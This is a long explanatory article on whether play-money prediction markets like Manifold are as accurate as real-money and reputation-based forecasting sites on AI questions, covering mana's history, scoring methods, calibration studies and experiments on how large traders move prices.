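# Are play-money markets like Manifold as reliable as real-money markets on AI?

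## How the four platforms work, and who trusts play money

In a prediction market, people bet on future events by trading contracts whose value depends on what happens. A contract's price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. Writers on artificial intelligence often quote these estimates, on questions such as which company will have the best model this summer and when machines will match people at most work.

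Austin Chen and the brothers James and Stephen Grugett founded Manifold in December 2021. Its users bet a play currency called mana, which they cannot convert back into ordinary money. Kalshi traders bet dollars, and Polymarket traders bet a cryptocurrency token tied to the dollar. Metaculus users don't trade; they state probabilities and earn points and standing when their forecasts prove accurate. Forecasters disagree about whether to trust Manifold's prices as much as people trust the other three sites, and much of the disagreement is about what a person gets for being right.

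### From bets to probabilities

The basic contract is a share that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. The payment is one dollar on the real-money sites and one mana on Manifold. If a YES share costs 0.50 and a trader believes the true chance is 60%, the share is worth 0.60 to them on average, so they expect a profit of 0.10 from buying it. Buying raises the price and reduces the expected profit on further shares, until at 0.60 the trader has no reason to buy more. Someone who thinks the chance is only 40% buys NO shares, which cost 1 minus the YES price, and this pushes the YES price down. The price settles when traders on both sides no longer want to buy more or have no money left to do so.

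A trader who stakes ten times as much as another moves the price much more, so the method works only if the people who stake more tend to know more.

On Manifold, a new bet trades first against limit orders, which are other users' standing offers to trade at a fixed price. Whatever remains goes to an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and adjusts it by formula as people trade, so a question can work with only a handful of traders. Any user can create a question by paying a fee that funds the program, and the creator normally decides how the question resolves. Polymarket and Kalshi write their own questions.

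Metaculus's headline number, the community prediction, is a median of users' current forecasts that gives more weight to newer ones. Users cannot buy extra weight for their forecasts. If five people forecast 10%, 20%, 30%, 60% and 90%, the unweighted median is 30%, and it stays at 30% if the highest forecast rises to 99%.

### Two ways to score a forecast

A site is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often events happen, so events it puts at 40% should happen about 40% of the time. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

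- Forecast of 80%, and the event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- Forecast of 80%, and the event does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

A forecaster who says 80% five times and is right four times has perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.16. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 no matter what happens.

A worse forecaster can get a better Brier score by answering more predictable questions. Readers of Astral Codex Ten, a blog by Scott Alexander that regularly covers forecasting, worked through an example in a comment thread. Adam gives 99.9% on ten questions and nine come true. Bob gives 50% on ten other questions and five come true. Bob is perfectly calibrated and Adam is wildly overconfident, yet Adam gets the better score, about 0.10 to Bob's 0.25, because his questions had more predictable answers. Comparing two sites' Brier scores therefore means little unless both sites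 answered the same questions. One reader also complained that the formula barely separates a forecast of 1% from one of 0.01%, a hundredfold difference in risk that matters for rare disasters.

### What a user gets for being right

Polymarket and Kalshi pay winners in cash, and the winnings can be large. The economist Alan Cole knew enough tax and budget law to see that Elon Musk's cost-cutting office, DOGE, could not reduce federal spending by the amount named in a Kalshi market. He bet his life savings of $342,195 on NO and made 37% in a year, according to an early 2026 edition of Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*.

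Metaculus offers points and a place on a leaderboard, plus cash prizes in some tournaments. Manifold users who bet correctly gain mana, which they can use to place larger bets and create new questions, and they climb public rankings based on trading profit. The company says traders compete for "social prestige and a sense of progression." Mana has at times been more closely tied to dollars.

### What mana has been worth

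Manifold's *Community FAQ* (2022) describes the early scheme, in which users bought mana at 100 to the dollar. They could not sell it, because of gambling law, but they could hand it in at the same rate and Manifold would send the money to a charity of their choice. Manifold explained why when it announced the charity programme: "Prediction markets succeed when they require people to bet something they value." It added that users kept asking why they should care about fake currency. At that point, the people running the best-known play-money market largely accepted the sceptics' premise and were trying to give mana some real value.

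Mana's donation value proved expensive to maintain. From January 2024 Manifold capped donations at $10,000 a month to plan its spending. In April it announced that from 1 May a dollar of donations would take 1,000 mana instead of 100, which would cut the donation value of 100,000 mana from $1,000 to $100. In *You probably want to donate any Manifold currency this week*, Henri Thunberg (2024) urged holders to give before the deadline.

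Stephen Grugett wrote in Manifold's *Why pivot* that the company made the decision because "Manifold isn't working as a business." Users had bought about $130,000 of mana, while donations were on course to pass $500,000, most of it from a grant. Manifold wanted to offer cash prizes, which meant treating mana as a debt it might have to pay, and at the old rate the debt was too big. Grugett denied that the change was a devaluation, arguing that users gained a way to win cash, but agreed that it was "absolutely bad vibes." His brother James Grugett said that Manifold had lifted the monthly cap and would let inactive users donate at the old rate until the end of the year.

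Manifold introduced the cash prizes in September 2024 through a second currency, sweepcash, worth about a dollar per unit. The design relied on American sweepstakes law, which Alexander described in *Mantic Monday 5/13/24* (2024). Most states ban unlicensed gambling but permit prize sweepstakes, so a company can sell one kind of token, give away another kind as a bonus, and pay cash for the bonus tokens. Under Manifold's *Sweepstakes FAQ*, users received sweepcash for signing up, for daily activity, or as a gift with some purchases. They could withdraw only what they had won on a resolved market, with a $25 minimum, and only if they lived in one of 46 states. Manifold's staff chose which questions got a sweepcash market. Each sweepcash market appeared on the same page as the mana market but had separate trades and a separate price, and users could not exchange one currency for the other.

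Manifold's sweepstakes markets lasted about five months. In February 2025 the company announced their end with the slogan "Mana forever!", stopped issuing sweepcash and let the last markets run out. Stephen Grugett gave investors two reasons in a letter that March. He wrote that the Trump administration had removed the legal barriers that made sweepstakes attractive, which left Kalshi better placed, and that usage "fell short of expectations" because the product had become confusing and users associated the brand with play money. He reported that sign-ups and activity rose after the shutdown.

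Under the current rules, a new account starts with 1,000 mana and can earn another 1,000 by verifying a phone number. Users earn up to 25 mana a day for betting daily, 100 a week for creating a question and 1,000 for each friend they bring in. They can also buy mana, once again at roughly 100 to the dollar, but they cannot cash it out. Manifold offers every user a free daily loan worth 1% to 3% of their open positions, and paying members can borrow more at 0.03% a day, or about 11.6% a year. According to Manifold's *New financial system* (2026), the company also tried paying 5% annual interest on open bets in January 2026 but soon stopped, partly because users were creating fake markets to collect the interest. Legal Sports Report's *Manifold Markets Review* (2026) confirms that new accounts still received free mana in November. Charity donations had not returned by May 2026, when Manifold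 users were betting on whether a future overhaul would bring them back.

### The case for mana

Defenders of play money argue that it gives skilled predictors more influence over prices. A rich newcomer can move a Polymarket price on the first day, but a large balance on Manifold mostly reflects a record of correct predictions. Manifold's staff write in the FAQ, "The main way to earn mana is by being a skilled predictor." Buying mana could weaken this link between balance and skill, but regular users show little interest in buying it. In the discussion under the 2026 loan rules, one said that buying mana "would feel like pay-to-win."

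The other half of the argument is that anyone can join in under a minute without a deposit and ask about anything, including matters that need a judgement call. That helps with AI, where the real-money sites have offered little choice. When Alexander looked at Polymarket's "best AI" questions in January 2026, the June version did not list Google as an option and no question ran past the middle of the year. Stephen Grugett also told investors that a "significant fraction" of active users work at firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the trading company Jane Street. He was making a pitch and gave no figure, but if the claim is even roughly true, some of the people betting on AI questions know the subject from working in the field.

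The founders have also admitted failures. In 2023 a claimed room-temperature superconductor called LK-99 went viral, and Manifold's main market on it stayed too optimistic. Chen agreed with a critic that "dumb money" from Twitter had outweighed experienced traders for about a week. Chen had bet against the hype and made the largest profit on the market, worth around $2,000. Mana did move from credulous traders to sceptical ones, as the theory requires, but only after a week in which anyone who quoted the price was repeating the Twitter crowd's view.

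In a 2024 essay, a user with a 400-day betting streak made the most detailed attack on the link between mana and skill. The essay lists ways to get rich on Manifold without forecasting well. Users could buy mana or earn it by posting popular questions. They could bet on "whalebait", markets about how the site's richest users would spend their money. They could also bet that they would finish a task they had set themselves, gamble with borrowed mana and abandon the account if they lost, or read the news faster than others. The critic pointed out that Metaculus can weight forecasters directly by track record rather than by wealth.

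Another frequent user, who referred to Manifold as "we", replied that the 2024 overhaul had fixed about four and a half of the six problems. Question creators now paid for their own markets, the site hid whalebait and excluded it from the rankings, and loans were gone, so nobody could fall below zero. Metaculus hid the track-record version of its prediction while a question was open and showed the public only the plain community prediction.

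The reply was fair at the time, but part of it is now out of date. Loans are back, with larger limits for paying members, and according to Manifold's current FAQ, a heavily leveraged account can end up with a negative balance. The weekly bonus for posting a question also rewards activity. A balance is therefore a noisier measure of skill than the slogan suggests, though none of this shows that unskilled users hold most of the mana. The amount of noise also changes whenever Manifold changes its rules.

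### The case for dollars

People will do work for money that they wouldn't do for points. Before the 2024 US election, a French trader known as Theo commissioned private polls to guide bets of tens of millions of dollars on Polymarket. A trader who won about $70,000 betting on the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize seems to have searched the Nobel website's directories until they found a draft of the announcement. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum who now criticizes the direction of these markets, acknowledges that they are big enough to support full-time traders. The frequent user who defended Manifold also argued that in real-money markets, bad traders' losses pay good traders to correct the prices.

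The critic replied that people explain their reasoning in the comments when the stakes are low, which improves everyone's forecasts, but keep quiet when the stakes are high. The critic described Polymarket's comment sections as basically spam.

A bigger difficulty for AI questions is that the incentive to research them depends on the size of the market. Sports made up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's in January 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* of that month. Several thousand people had put $6 million into a Polymarket question about Iran's supreme leader, and a market that large can repay a week of research. A market where the most anyone can win is a few hundred dollars can't, so using real money adds much less there. The play-money and real-money crowds also overlap. Marcus Abramovich, who described himself in 2024 as the top forecaster on Manifold,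 had made tens of thousands of dollars on Polymarket.

### The case for reputation, and Alexander's changing mind

Metaculus users can forecast on as many questions as they like without drawing down a balance. A Manifold trader has a limited balance and must choose where it will earn most, so errors that offer little profit go uncorrected. In 2022, Alexander asked Manifold users which of six possible book reviews would get more than 125 likes. Only 44% of his reviews had done so, but traders gave all six a higher chance than that. He suspected that people were buying YES to vote for books they wanted him to cover, and that nobody wanted to tie up mana for a year to correct them. He thought Metaculus would have got it right, since its users have a reason to forecast on every question and lose nothing by doing so.

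That comes from Astral Codex Ten's *Play Money And Reputation Systems* (February 2022). Regulation then kept most real-money markets out of the United States, so the practical choice was between substitutes for them. "I used to be really skeptical here," Alexander wrote, but Metaculus and Manifold had softened his view. He liked that Manifold's trading is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one bettor wins another loses, so a profit shows that you did better than other people. Buying mana doesn't raise a user's rank, because the site ranks users by profit, not balance.

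Alexander was harder on Metaculus points, which at the time were positive-sum. On one question about a Russian invasion of Ukraine, a user stood to gain 58 points if it happened and 32 if it did not. He imagined Susan, who researches each question for an hour and is always right, and Randy, who goes with his gut and answers 360 questions in the same hour. A perfect answer earned about four times as much as a lazy one, roughly 200 points against 50, so Randy would finish with 360 ÷ 4, or 90, times Susan's score. Alexander conceded that the actual leaderboard was full of excellent forecasters, presumably because few people bother to play like Randy. But he had never heard anyone mention their Metaculus score to impress someone, which is a problem for a system that rewards people with reputation. A Metaculus employee replied in the comments that tournaments use different scoring, under which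 a high rank does mean beating other forecasters.

By November 2024 Alexander had moved further. Just before the presidential election, Polymarket gave Donald Trump about a 60% chance, while Metaculus and Manifold were near 50%. When Trump won, many people took it as a victory for real money. Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced* why the result barely changed his view. He had been 90% sure that Metaculus was more accurate than Polymarket, which is odds of 9 to 1. Trump's win was 50% likely if Metaculus was right and 60% likely if Polymarket was, so he multiplied the odds by 50/60 to get 7.5 to 1, or 88% confidence. The longer record had persuaded him that "soft" incentives work as well as money, which he had not expected. He placed Manifold "about halfway between monetary and reputational systems." But much of his evidence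 favoured Metaculus, which had also beaten Manifold in his own forecasting contest, so his change of view supports unpaid forecasting more firmly than it supports Manifold's play money.

In January 2026 he was asking for real money again, though not because he had lost faith in the alternatives. Large legal markets now existed, and they were mostly about sport. He wanted what he called the original Manifold vision with dollars in it: a site where any user can write a question, settle it, and take a share of the trading volume as a reward. Manifold's team told him that Polymarket and Kalshi already dominated real-money betting. Polymarket's people cited regulation and the risk that badly written questions would embarrass them. (Stephen Grugett has since announced MNX, a separate real-money exchange for AI-related contracts.)

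The same column makes the more radical suggestion that play-money markets for bots could give answers as trustworthy as those of an ideal real-money market for humans. If AI systems come to forecast as well as the best people, and can study a question for pennies, nobody has to be paid to research it carefully. Manifold's enormous supply of questions would then become its main asset. Alexander expected this to happen in 2027. But bots built on the same few models will tend to make the same mistakes, whether or not they bet real money, and a group that shares its mistakes is not much more accurate than one of its members.

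## How accurate the platforms have been on the same questions

One critic of Manifold quotes average Brier scores of 0.111 for Metaculus and 0.168 for Manifold (lower is better). The scores come from different questions, which alone could explain the gap.

Suppose two sites have users who always know the true odds. On an event with a 5% chance they answer 5%, which scores 0.0475 on average. On a coin flip they answer 50% and score 0.25. Site A has eight long shots and two coin flips, so it averages 0.088. Site B has two long shots and eight coin flips, so it averages 0.21. Site B looks more than twice as bad, although none of its users made a mistake. Manifold users do open markets on coins and dice, and thousands more on whether they will keep to their own plans.

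### Football and everything else

Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, compared TradeSports, an Irish real-money exchange, with NewsFutures, a play-money site, on the same 208 American football games in autumn 2003. For each game, they measured how far the last trade price before noon on game day was from the result. The average error was 0.439 with real money and 0.436 with play money. The gap is well within its standard error of 0.016, so neither site was measurably more accurate. The two markets ranked 11th and 12th in a forecasting contest against 1,947 people. Their prices differed by 3.4 points on average, which suggests that they weren't both copying the same bookmaker.

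Emile Servan-Schreiber ran NewsFutures, so he had an interest in the outcome, but he and his co-authors gave a good reason not to generalise from the football results. Newspapers and television already examine every team in detail, and fans follow the coverage for fun, so nobody has to pay bettors to dig up information. The market mostly combines opinions that people already hold.

For non-sports events, however, *Statistical tests of real‐money versus play‐money prediction markets* (Rosenbloom and Notz, 2006) found that real-money markets were significantly more accurate than play-money markets.

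The 2006 finding is more relevant to AI than the football one. To predict whether a model will pass some benchmark by December, a bettor has to follow release schedules, understand the test and guess what the laboratories haven't published, which takes more work than reading the sports pages. If money persuades people to do this work, it should help on AI questions. But many AI markets are too small to repay the effort, so the 2006 result is a reason to expect some benefit from real money on AI questions, but it doesn't show how much.

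### Manifold against its rivals

In an early comparison, a Metaculus employee scored both sites on 64 yes-or-no questions that a bot had copied from Metaculus to Manifold. The employee averaged each site's score over the time both had the question open. Metaculus scored 0.084 and Manifold 0.107, where lower is better, and Metaculus did better on 48 of the 64 questions. Someone who always gives the actual outcome a 71% chance scores about 0.084, and someone who gives it 67% scores about 0.107.

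If the 64 questions were independent, the gap would be too consistent to put down to luck, but many were about the war in Ukraine, so one good or bad judgement about the war could count many times. The bot's operator also picked the questions by personal preference, and the questions had far more forecasters on Metaculus. Some of the Manifold markets went stale because few people traded on them. The comparison is therefore a fair test of the numbers a reader would have seen on the two sites, but a poor test of play money itself. Astral Codex Ten reported a poll on Manifold in which the site's users also rated Metaculus as more accurate than either Manifold or Polymarket.

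First Sigma's *What can we learn from scoring different election forecasts?* scored several platforms on ten questions about the 2022 US midterms, using their prices from the evening before the vote. The questions covered control of the House and Senate, six Senate races and two governorships. Metaculus came first, followed by the polling model FiveThirtyEight. Manifold was close to the average, and the real-money sites Polymarket and PredictIt were below it. Arpitrage's *Loss for Prediction Markets in the Election* also scored the midterms and put Metaculus well ahead of Manifold, which was slightly ahead of FiveThirtyEight.

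In the 2024 election, by contrast, Polymarket appeared to be more accurate than Manifold. A Manifold user had promised to compare the two platforms' forecasts at several dates before the vote, and not to bet on the result. After the vote, the user wrote that Polymarket had given Donald Trump higher odds in basically every swing state and Republicans higher odds in the Senate races. The user called Manifold's forecasts "quite good" but Polymarket's "even better", and expected to rule against Manifold.

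Neither election is much evidence of which platforms are more accurate, because races held on the same night are not independent tests. When polls underestimate a party, they tend to do so almost everywhere, so whichever site leaned towards that party wins nearly every comparison. First Sigma had warned that the 2024 comparison between sites would be largely a matter of chance for this reason. The real-money sites leaned further towards the Republicans in both years, which hurt their accuracy in 2022 and helped it in 2024. Maxim Lott found that real-money markets and FiveThirtyEight were about equally accurate over a longer series of elections.

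In 2025, an undergraduate described a plan on Manifold to avoid this problem by pairing Manifold and Polymarket on at least 150 questions from sport, politics, economics, cryptocurrency and awards. The student would compare prices one week before resolution and keep only questions that were plausibly independent. Before the student had posted any results, Manifold users gave Polymarket a 55% chance of proving significantly more accurate. A sample of 150 can easily miss a modest advantage, so the 55% reflects more confidence in Polymarket than it first appears to.

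An early plot of about 100 of the pairs showed one likely source of that advantage. On some questions, such as how many SpaceX Starship launches would reach space in 2024, Polymarket's price kept moving while Manifold's didn't change for weeks because nobody on Manifold was paying attention. But real money also caused problems. Polymarket's question on whether Trump would create a national Bitcoin reserve in his first 100 days stood at 10% when Manifold's traders thought he had already done it, and a Manifold user blamed people manipulating Polymarket's system for settling disputes. The student decided to exclude such cases, which makes sense for a test of forecasting skill, but anyone who quoted the 10% would still have been misled.

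The largest collection of matched markets is *Calibration City*, for which the pseudonymous developer wasabipesto had linked 931 markets across Kalshi, Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket by 2025. Kalshi was the most accurate overall, by only a few percent, but no site was the most accurate on every topic. Kalshi and Polymarket did well on sport, and Metaculus did best on science. Manifold ranked low enough that its co-founder Austin Chen said he was "slightly peeved" and hoped the team would work out why.

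The small gaps in that ranking are hard to interpret. The collection includes questions about events that traders considered very unlikely all along, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2023. Every site scores well on those questions, which pulls the averages together. Many of the links also join only two of the four sites, so the platforms did not all face the same questions.

### Too optimistic early, accurate late

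Two recent studies of Manifold's calibration seem to disagree. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 6,272 markets about events outside the life of the person who asked the question. YES happened only 0.9 percentage points less often than the final prices implied. An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, found prices about 8 points too high.

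Both can be right because they took the prices at different times. The LessWrong figure is for markets three days old, and it shrank to about 1 point three days before resolution. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern when they looked at earlier prices:

| Point in the market's life | Average overstatement of YES |
|---|---|
| Opening | 7.6 points |
| Three days after opening | 6.0 points |
| One week after opening | 6.5 points |
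| One week before closing | 1.3 points |
| Final price | 0.9 points |

The error begins with the default opening price of 50%. About 90% of these markets opened there, but only 42% of them resolved YES, so the typical price was too high before anyone had traded. Trading then corrected it slowly, and half the markets had no more than a dozen traders besides the creator. Towards the end, much of the correction came from news. Once a company has released a model, a market on the release goes to 99%, and if the deadline is tomorrow and nothing has appeared, it falls to 1% or 2%. Good calibration is easy at that stage because the outcome is almost known.

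The two one-week rows in the table cover the same 4,356 markets, so a change in the questions can't explain the improvement. Markets priced at 50% a week after opening resolved YES about 41% of the time, compared with about 48% for markets at that price a week before closing.

The 8-point figure is less certain than the others. The LessWrong author excluded markets that lasted less than a week or attracted fewer than three traders, and a commenter pointed out that nobody can know either fact when making a forecast. The author agreed and said the post would return to draft. The sample also included 6,082 markets tagged as 2024 New Year's resolutions, of which only 16% resolved YES, and these probably account for much of the excess. Still, Chen and colleagues used different selection rules and found 6 points at the same age, so the early bias is real, though its exact size is uncertain.

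The early figures are usually the safer guide for someone quoting a price. Many markets resolve before their deadline, so people can see how old a market is but can't be sure it is a week from its end.

Good calibration also doesn't mean traders know much. For markets on outside events created since January 2025, Chen and colleagues report a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.183 a day after opening and 0.062 at the end. Giving every question the same average chance would have scored about 0.24, so the score after a day of trading was about a quarter better than that baseline.

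### Whether more money buys more accuracy

If money improves forecasts, markets with more money in them should be more accurate. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026) tested this on about 13,500 Kalshi and Polymarket markets from January 2024 to March 2026, excluding categories its author thought could never be useful. The author, a former Metaculus chief technology officer, runs a company that sells AI forecasts, so he competes with these markets.

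Higher trading volume was associated with better accuracy only in markets that lasted 90 days or more, roughly a quarter of the sample. He found no statistically significant relationship in shorter markets. He suggests that exciting topics may attract many poorly informed bets before experts arrive, or that much of the volume may come from a few people placing very large bets.

Manifold shows a similar limit at a much smaller scale. In the LessWrong analysis, accuracy improved as trading volume rose to about 10,000 mana (around $100 to buy), then stopped improving. Most of the gain came from the first 1,000 mana, so a market needs some trading to be worth quoting.

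Part of the reason may be that traders can make money without learning anything about the event. Joshua Della Vedova's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* (2026) studied 222 million trades and found that automated traders had earned $133 million by trading at better prices, not by having better information about the outcomes. Ordinary traders picked the winning side 51.3% of the time and still lost money.

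None of this evidence directly compares real-money markets with play-money ones. The Asterisk author wanted to include Manifold and Metaculus but found too few questions in common. He concluded that the companies running the big real-money markets haven't shown that these markets are more accurate than older forecasting methods.

Hypermind, a play-money company, claims in its *Accuracy Report* (July 2026) that its forecasts are "essentially at parity" with those of Polymarket and Kalshi on both Brier score and calibration. Hypermind was assessing its own product. It says it used "matched methodology", but scoring two sites by the same method is not enough if they answered different questions. Even if the claim is right, it is evidence about Hypermind's users and questions, not Manifold's.

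### AI questions that have resolved

The largest record on AI comes from the same LessWrong analysis, so the figures are provisional. It covers 4,215 Manifold markets tagged as AI, 32% of which resolved YES. The analysis uses a skill score, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting 32% for every question. The markets scored 0.165 three days after opening, 0.312 halfway through and 0.637 three days before resolution, equivalent to Brier scores of about 0.18, 0.15 and 0.08.

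Sports markets started at almost the same level, 0.169, while US politics started at 0.253. So AI as a whole is not unusually hard for Manifold's traders, though the starting level varies a lot between AI topics. Markets about ChatGPT started at 0.305, those about language models in general at 0.113 and those about AI safety at 0.109.

Metaculus's record on AI is smaller and older. On 46 resolved AI questions, the final community prediction had an average Brier score of 0.198. On the 13 that were already open a year before they resolved, the prediction at that point scored 0.254, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Metaculus replied with an analysis of all its AI forecasts, which found that they clearly beat simple baselines. It objected that calling its forecasts "near chance" relied either on a small subset of its questions or on a questionable view of which Brier scores count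 as near chance. The objection about sample size is fair for the 13-question result.

Manifold's 0.08 and Metaculus's 0.198 don't show that Manifold is more accurate on AI. Concluding that it is would repeat the mistake of the critic who compared 0.111 with 0.168, this time in Manifold's favour.

A proper comparison needs AI questions that appeared on several sites under the same rules, and the real-money sites have offered few. The Asterisk article counted only dozens of markets on Kalshi and Polymarket about which lab would have the top AI model by a given date, with $25 million traded in total. Kalshi's weekly version uses the rankings from Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. A Manifold question about the "best" model may look the same but resolve differently, because its creator judges the outcome.

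The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad raised the same difficulty. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-level scores that July, but the Olympiad's coordinators graded Google's answers, while OpenAI had former medallists grade its model's answers. A market that required official grading and one that accepted a company's own claim covered different events, even if both were titled "AI wins IMO gold".

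Matching questions across platforms is slow, even on easier subjects. Manifund's *Comparing forecasting platform accuracy* describes a project that matched 43 questions across Polymarket, Metaculus and Manifold. The team held back the results because it was still finding errors in the data. The student who wrote the Polymarket thesis once mistakenly paired a market on a November 2024 interest-rate decision with one on the decision a year earlier.

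Even a few dozen AI pairs would probably be too few to show which site is more accurate. Suppose Polymarket comes closer to the outcome than Manifold on 60% of AI questions. A standard test that counts which site was closer would detect that advantage about three times in four with 150 independent pairs, but only about one time in three with 40. Weekly leaderboard markets would add pairs faster, but their results all depend on the same few companies, so 40 of them would provide much less evidence than 40 independent pairs.

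## Whether large traders distort Manifold's prices

Many AI questions have no matching market on another site, so readers who want a probability have only Manifold's price. Sometimes one or two people have set that price. Forecasters use the term "whale" for a trader with enough currency to move a market alone, and moving a small Manifold market doesn't take much currency.

### What it costs to move a price

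Manifold's automated market maker keeps a reserve of YES shares and a reserve of NO shares for each market. If it has y YES shares and n NO shares, the price of YES is n/(n + y). Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, explain what happens when someone spends x mana on YES:

1. The program turns the x mana into x YES shares and x NO shares and adds them to its reserves.
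2. It gives the buyer enough YES shares to bring the product of the two reserves, y × n, back to what it was before the trade.

Suppose a market holds 1,000 YES and 1,000 NO shares, so the price is 50% and the product of the two reserves is 1,000,000. A large trader spends 2,000 mana on YES, which raises both reserves to 3,000. The program then gives the trader 2,667 YES shares, which leaves 333 YES and 3,000 NO and restores the product. The price rises to 3,000/3,333, or 90%. At the 2023–24 purchase rate, those 2,000 mana cost about $20. A new user's two free bonuses of 1,000 mana each would now cover the whole bet.

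Moving a price takes more mana near the extremes. In the same market, going from 50% to 55% costs 106 mana, while going from 90% to 95% costs 1,359. These costs rise in proportion to the reserves. The real formula also includes a weight that lets a market open at a price other than 50%, but for a market that opens at 50%, the formula reduces to the rule above. Later trades cannot dilute a large trader's winnings because each share's payout is fixed at the time of purchase, according to Manifold's *Guide to Market Types*.

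Prices in heavily traded markets are much harder to move, partly because a large bet also has to fill other users' limit orders. In *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, one such market, a user spent 5,000 mana on YES and moved the price from 81% to 82%.

### Why people worry, and why prices might recover

Some users have far more mana than others, and anyone can buy more. In one AI market in 2023, a single user spent over 150,000 mana (about $1,500) on YES, 150 times what a new account starts with today.

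Many AI markets also have few traders. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* had 318 traders and 280,000 mana of trading. A stricter question about the same contest, *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal*, had 9 traders and 391 mana, less than half of a sign-up bonus. Both pages show a percentage in the same format, so someone who quotes the second might not notice how little trading produced it.

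Other traders also have to risk mana to correct a price that a whale has moved. In the worked example, someone has to spend 667 mana on NO to bring the price back from 90% to 50%. Even if 50% is the right probability, they have a 50% chance of losing all of it, and they can't use that mana for other bets in the meantime.

Defenders of prediction markets reply that correcting the price is a very good bet. The 667 mana buys 2,667 NO shares, which are worth 1,333 mana on average if the true chance is 50%. The corrector therefore gains an average of 667 mana at the whale's expense, and the whale would have to spend another 2,000 mana to push the price back up. In a 2009 model by Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea, manipulators can even make prices more accurate, because the money they lose attracts better-informed traders.

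With Austin Chen's permission, Scott Alexander spent 200 mana, about $2, to push a Manifold market on a scandal involving Chen from 4% to 95%. Forty minutes later it was back at 4%.

But an error like a 95% chance of a scandal is easy to spot, and traders had a good idea of what the price should be. Less obvious errors can last. In *How I Learned To Stop Trusting Prediction Markets and Love the Arbitrage*, a Manifold trader describes a market on whether Donald Trump would be president on 1 January 2026. Its price was 10 points higher than in the current markets on whether he would win the election. The market had plenty of mana in it, but people had forgotten about it.

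### An AI market where the whales were right

The user who spent 150,000 mana bet on whether a well-known group would publish another statement on AI risk by the end of May 2023. Insiders knew one was coming because the Center for AI Safety was collecting signatures for its one-sentence warning about extinction, which it released on 30 May. A Manifold employee later interviewed some of the traders and reconstructed what happened.

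Traders who knew nothing of the plan quickly pushed the price from 50% to 10%. One user then kept buying YES in bets of about 300 mana, and others kept pushing the price back down. The market's creator started buying too. Some commenters suspected inside information, while others feared that the creator planned to buy YES cheaply and then resolve the market falsely. Manifold promised to overrule a false resolution. Several insiders agreed not to buy above 55%, so that they could keep buying cheaply without giving themselves away. They also flooded the comments with jokes so that people would think the price was a prank.

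One of Manifold's best forecasters was 95% sure that somebody had inside information, but he put the chance that the statement would appear by the end of May at only 55%. He bet on NO and lost heavily. The price was still 59% when a signatory saw the statement go live and bought YES shares until it reached 92%.

In this market, the traders who bet against the big buyers made the forecast worse. They could not tell an insider from a cheat or someone betting as a joke, because all three place the same bets. Big bets on inside information can also be wrong. In *How well did Manifold predict GPT-4?*, a Manifold employee describes meeting people who said they were trading on private knowledge of GPT-4's launch date. One bet everything on a certain date and lost, apparently because the launch was delayed.

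### Pushing 817 markets at random

When a price stays high after a large bet, the trader may have distorted it or may have known something. Rasooly and Rozzi avoided this problem by making bets that were not based on any information. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they took 817 Manifold markets, many of them about AI, and randomly chose whether to push each price up 5 points, push it down 5 points or leave it alone. No push cost more than 200 mana, or $2. If other traders fully corrected the pushes, the 10-point gap between the markets pushed up and those pushed down would close.

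| Time after the bets | Gap between the groups | Share of the gap that had closed |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points | – |
| One week | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

Two months after a single bet costing $2 or less, the average price was still shifted by almost 3 points. That is less than the roughly 6 points by which young Manifold markets overstate YES, but the experimenters bet only once in each market. Someone who wanted to keep a price high could bet again whenever it fell.

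Their simulations suggest why the correction stalls. They gave eleven simulated traders estimates spaced evenly from 0% to 100%, then pushed the price from 50% to 55%. Traders who thought 55% was too high bought more NO, but each stopped early because a larger bet was riskier, so the price went only about 40% of the way back. When the traders treated the new price as evidence and revised their estimates, it recovered less. When they adopted the market price as their estimate, it didn't recover at all. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) also used a simulation, and found that how much a large trader distorted prices, and for how long, depended partly on how much the other traders followed the herd.

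Distortion by large traders is a particular problem for AI questions because few people can say with confidence whether the chance of a breakthrough is 50% or 55%. When a large trader moves the price by that much, the change looks like a reasonable opinion, so other traders don't hurry to reverse it.

In the half of markets with more traders, 33% of the gap closed within a week, compared with 17% in the half with fewer. That difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The difference was clearer between markets where someone had traded in the previous 24 hours, where 51% of the gap closed, and the rest, where 19% did. Markets on questions that also appeared on Metaculus recovered 47%, compared with 23% for the others, perhaps because traders could check the Metaculus forecast. Only about 9% of the markets were in that group. The experimenters did not assign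 any of these features at random, so busier markets may have recovered faster for other reasons.

Rasooly and Rozzi excluded the easiest markets to move, those with fewer than 10 traders, and the hardest, those that would have cost more than 200 mana to move. The first exclusion would rule out the small Olympiad market above. They also excluded questions due to resolve after 2025, which they thought might be relatively easy to manipulate. Their results therefore don't cover forecasts about AI in the 2030s, where a trader's effect on the price may last longer.

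### The same test with cash

When Manifold introduced sweepcash, the researchers could repeat the test with money that winners could withdraw. The site, the pricing formula and many of the users were the same, so this is the closest thing to a direct test of whether using cash protects a market from large traders.

The researchers pushed 110 sweepcash markets up or down by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72. Prices in the group they had pushed up stayed higher on every day they measured. To compare similar sweepcash and mana markets, they then looked only at those with some trading in the day before the bet. About a week later, 43% of the gap had closed in the sweepcash markets and 51% in the mana markets, so cash did not visibly speed up the correction.

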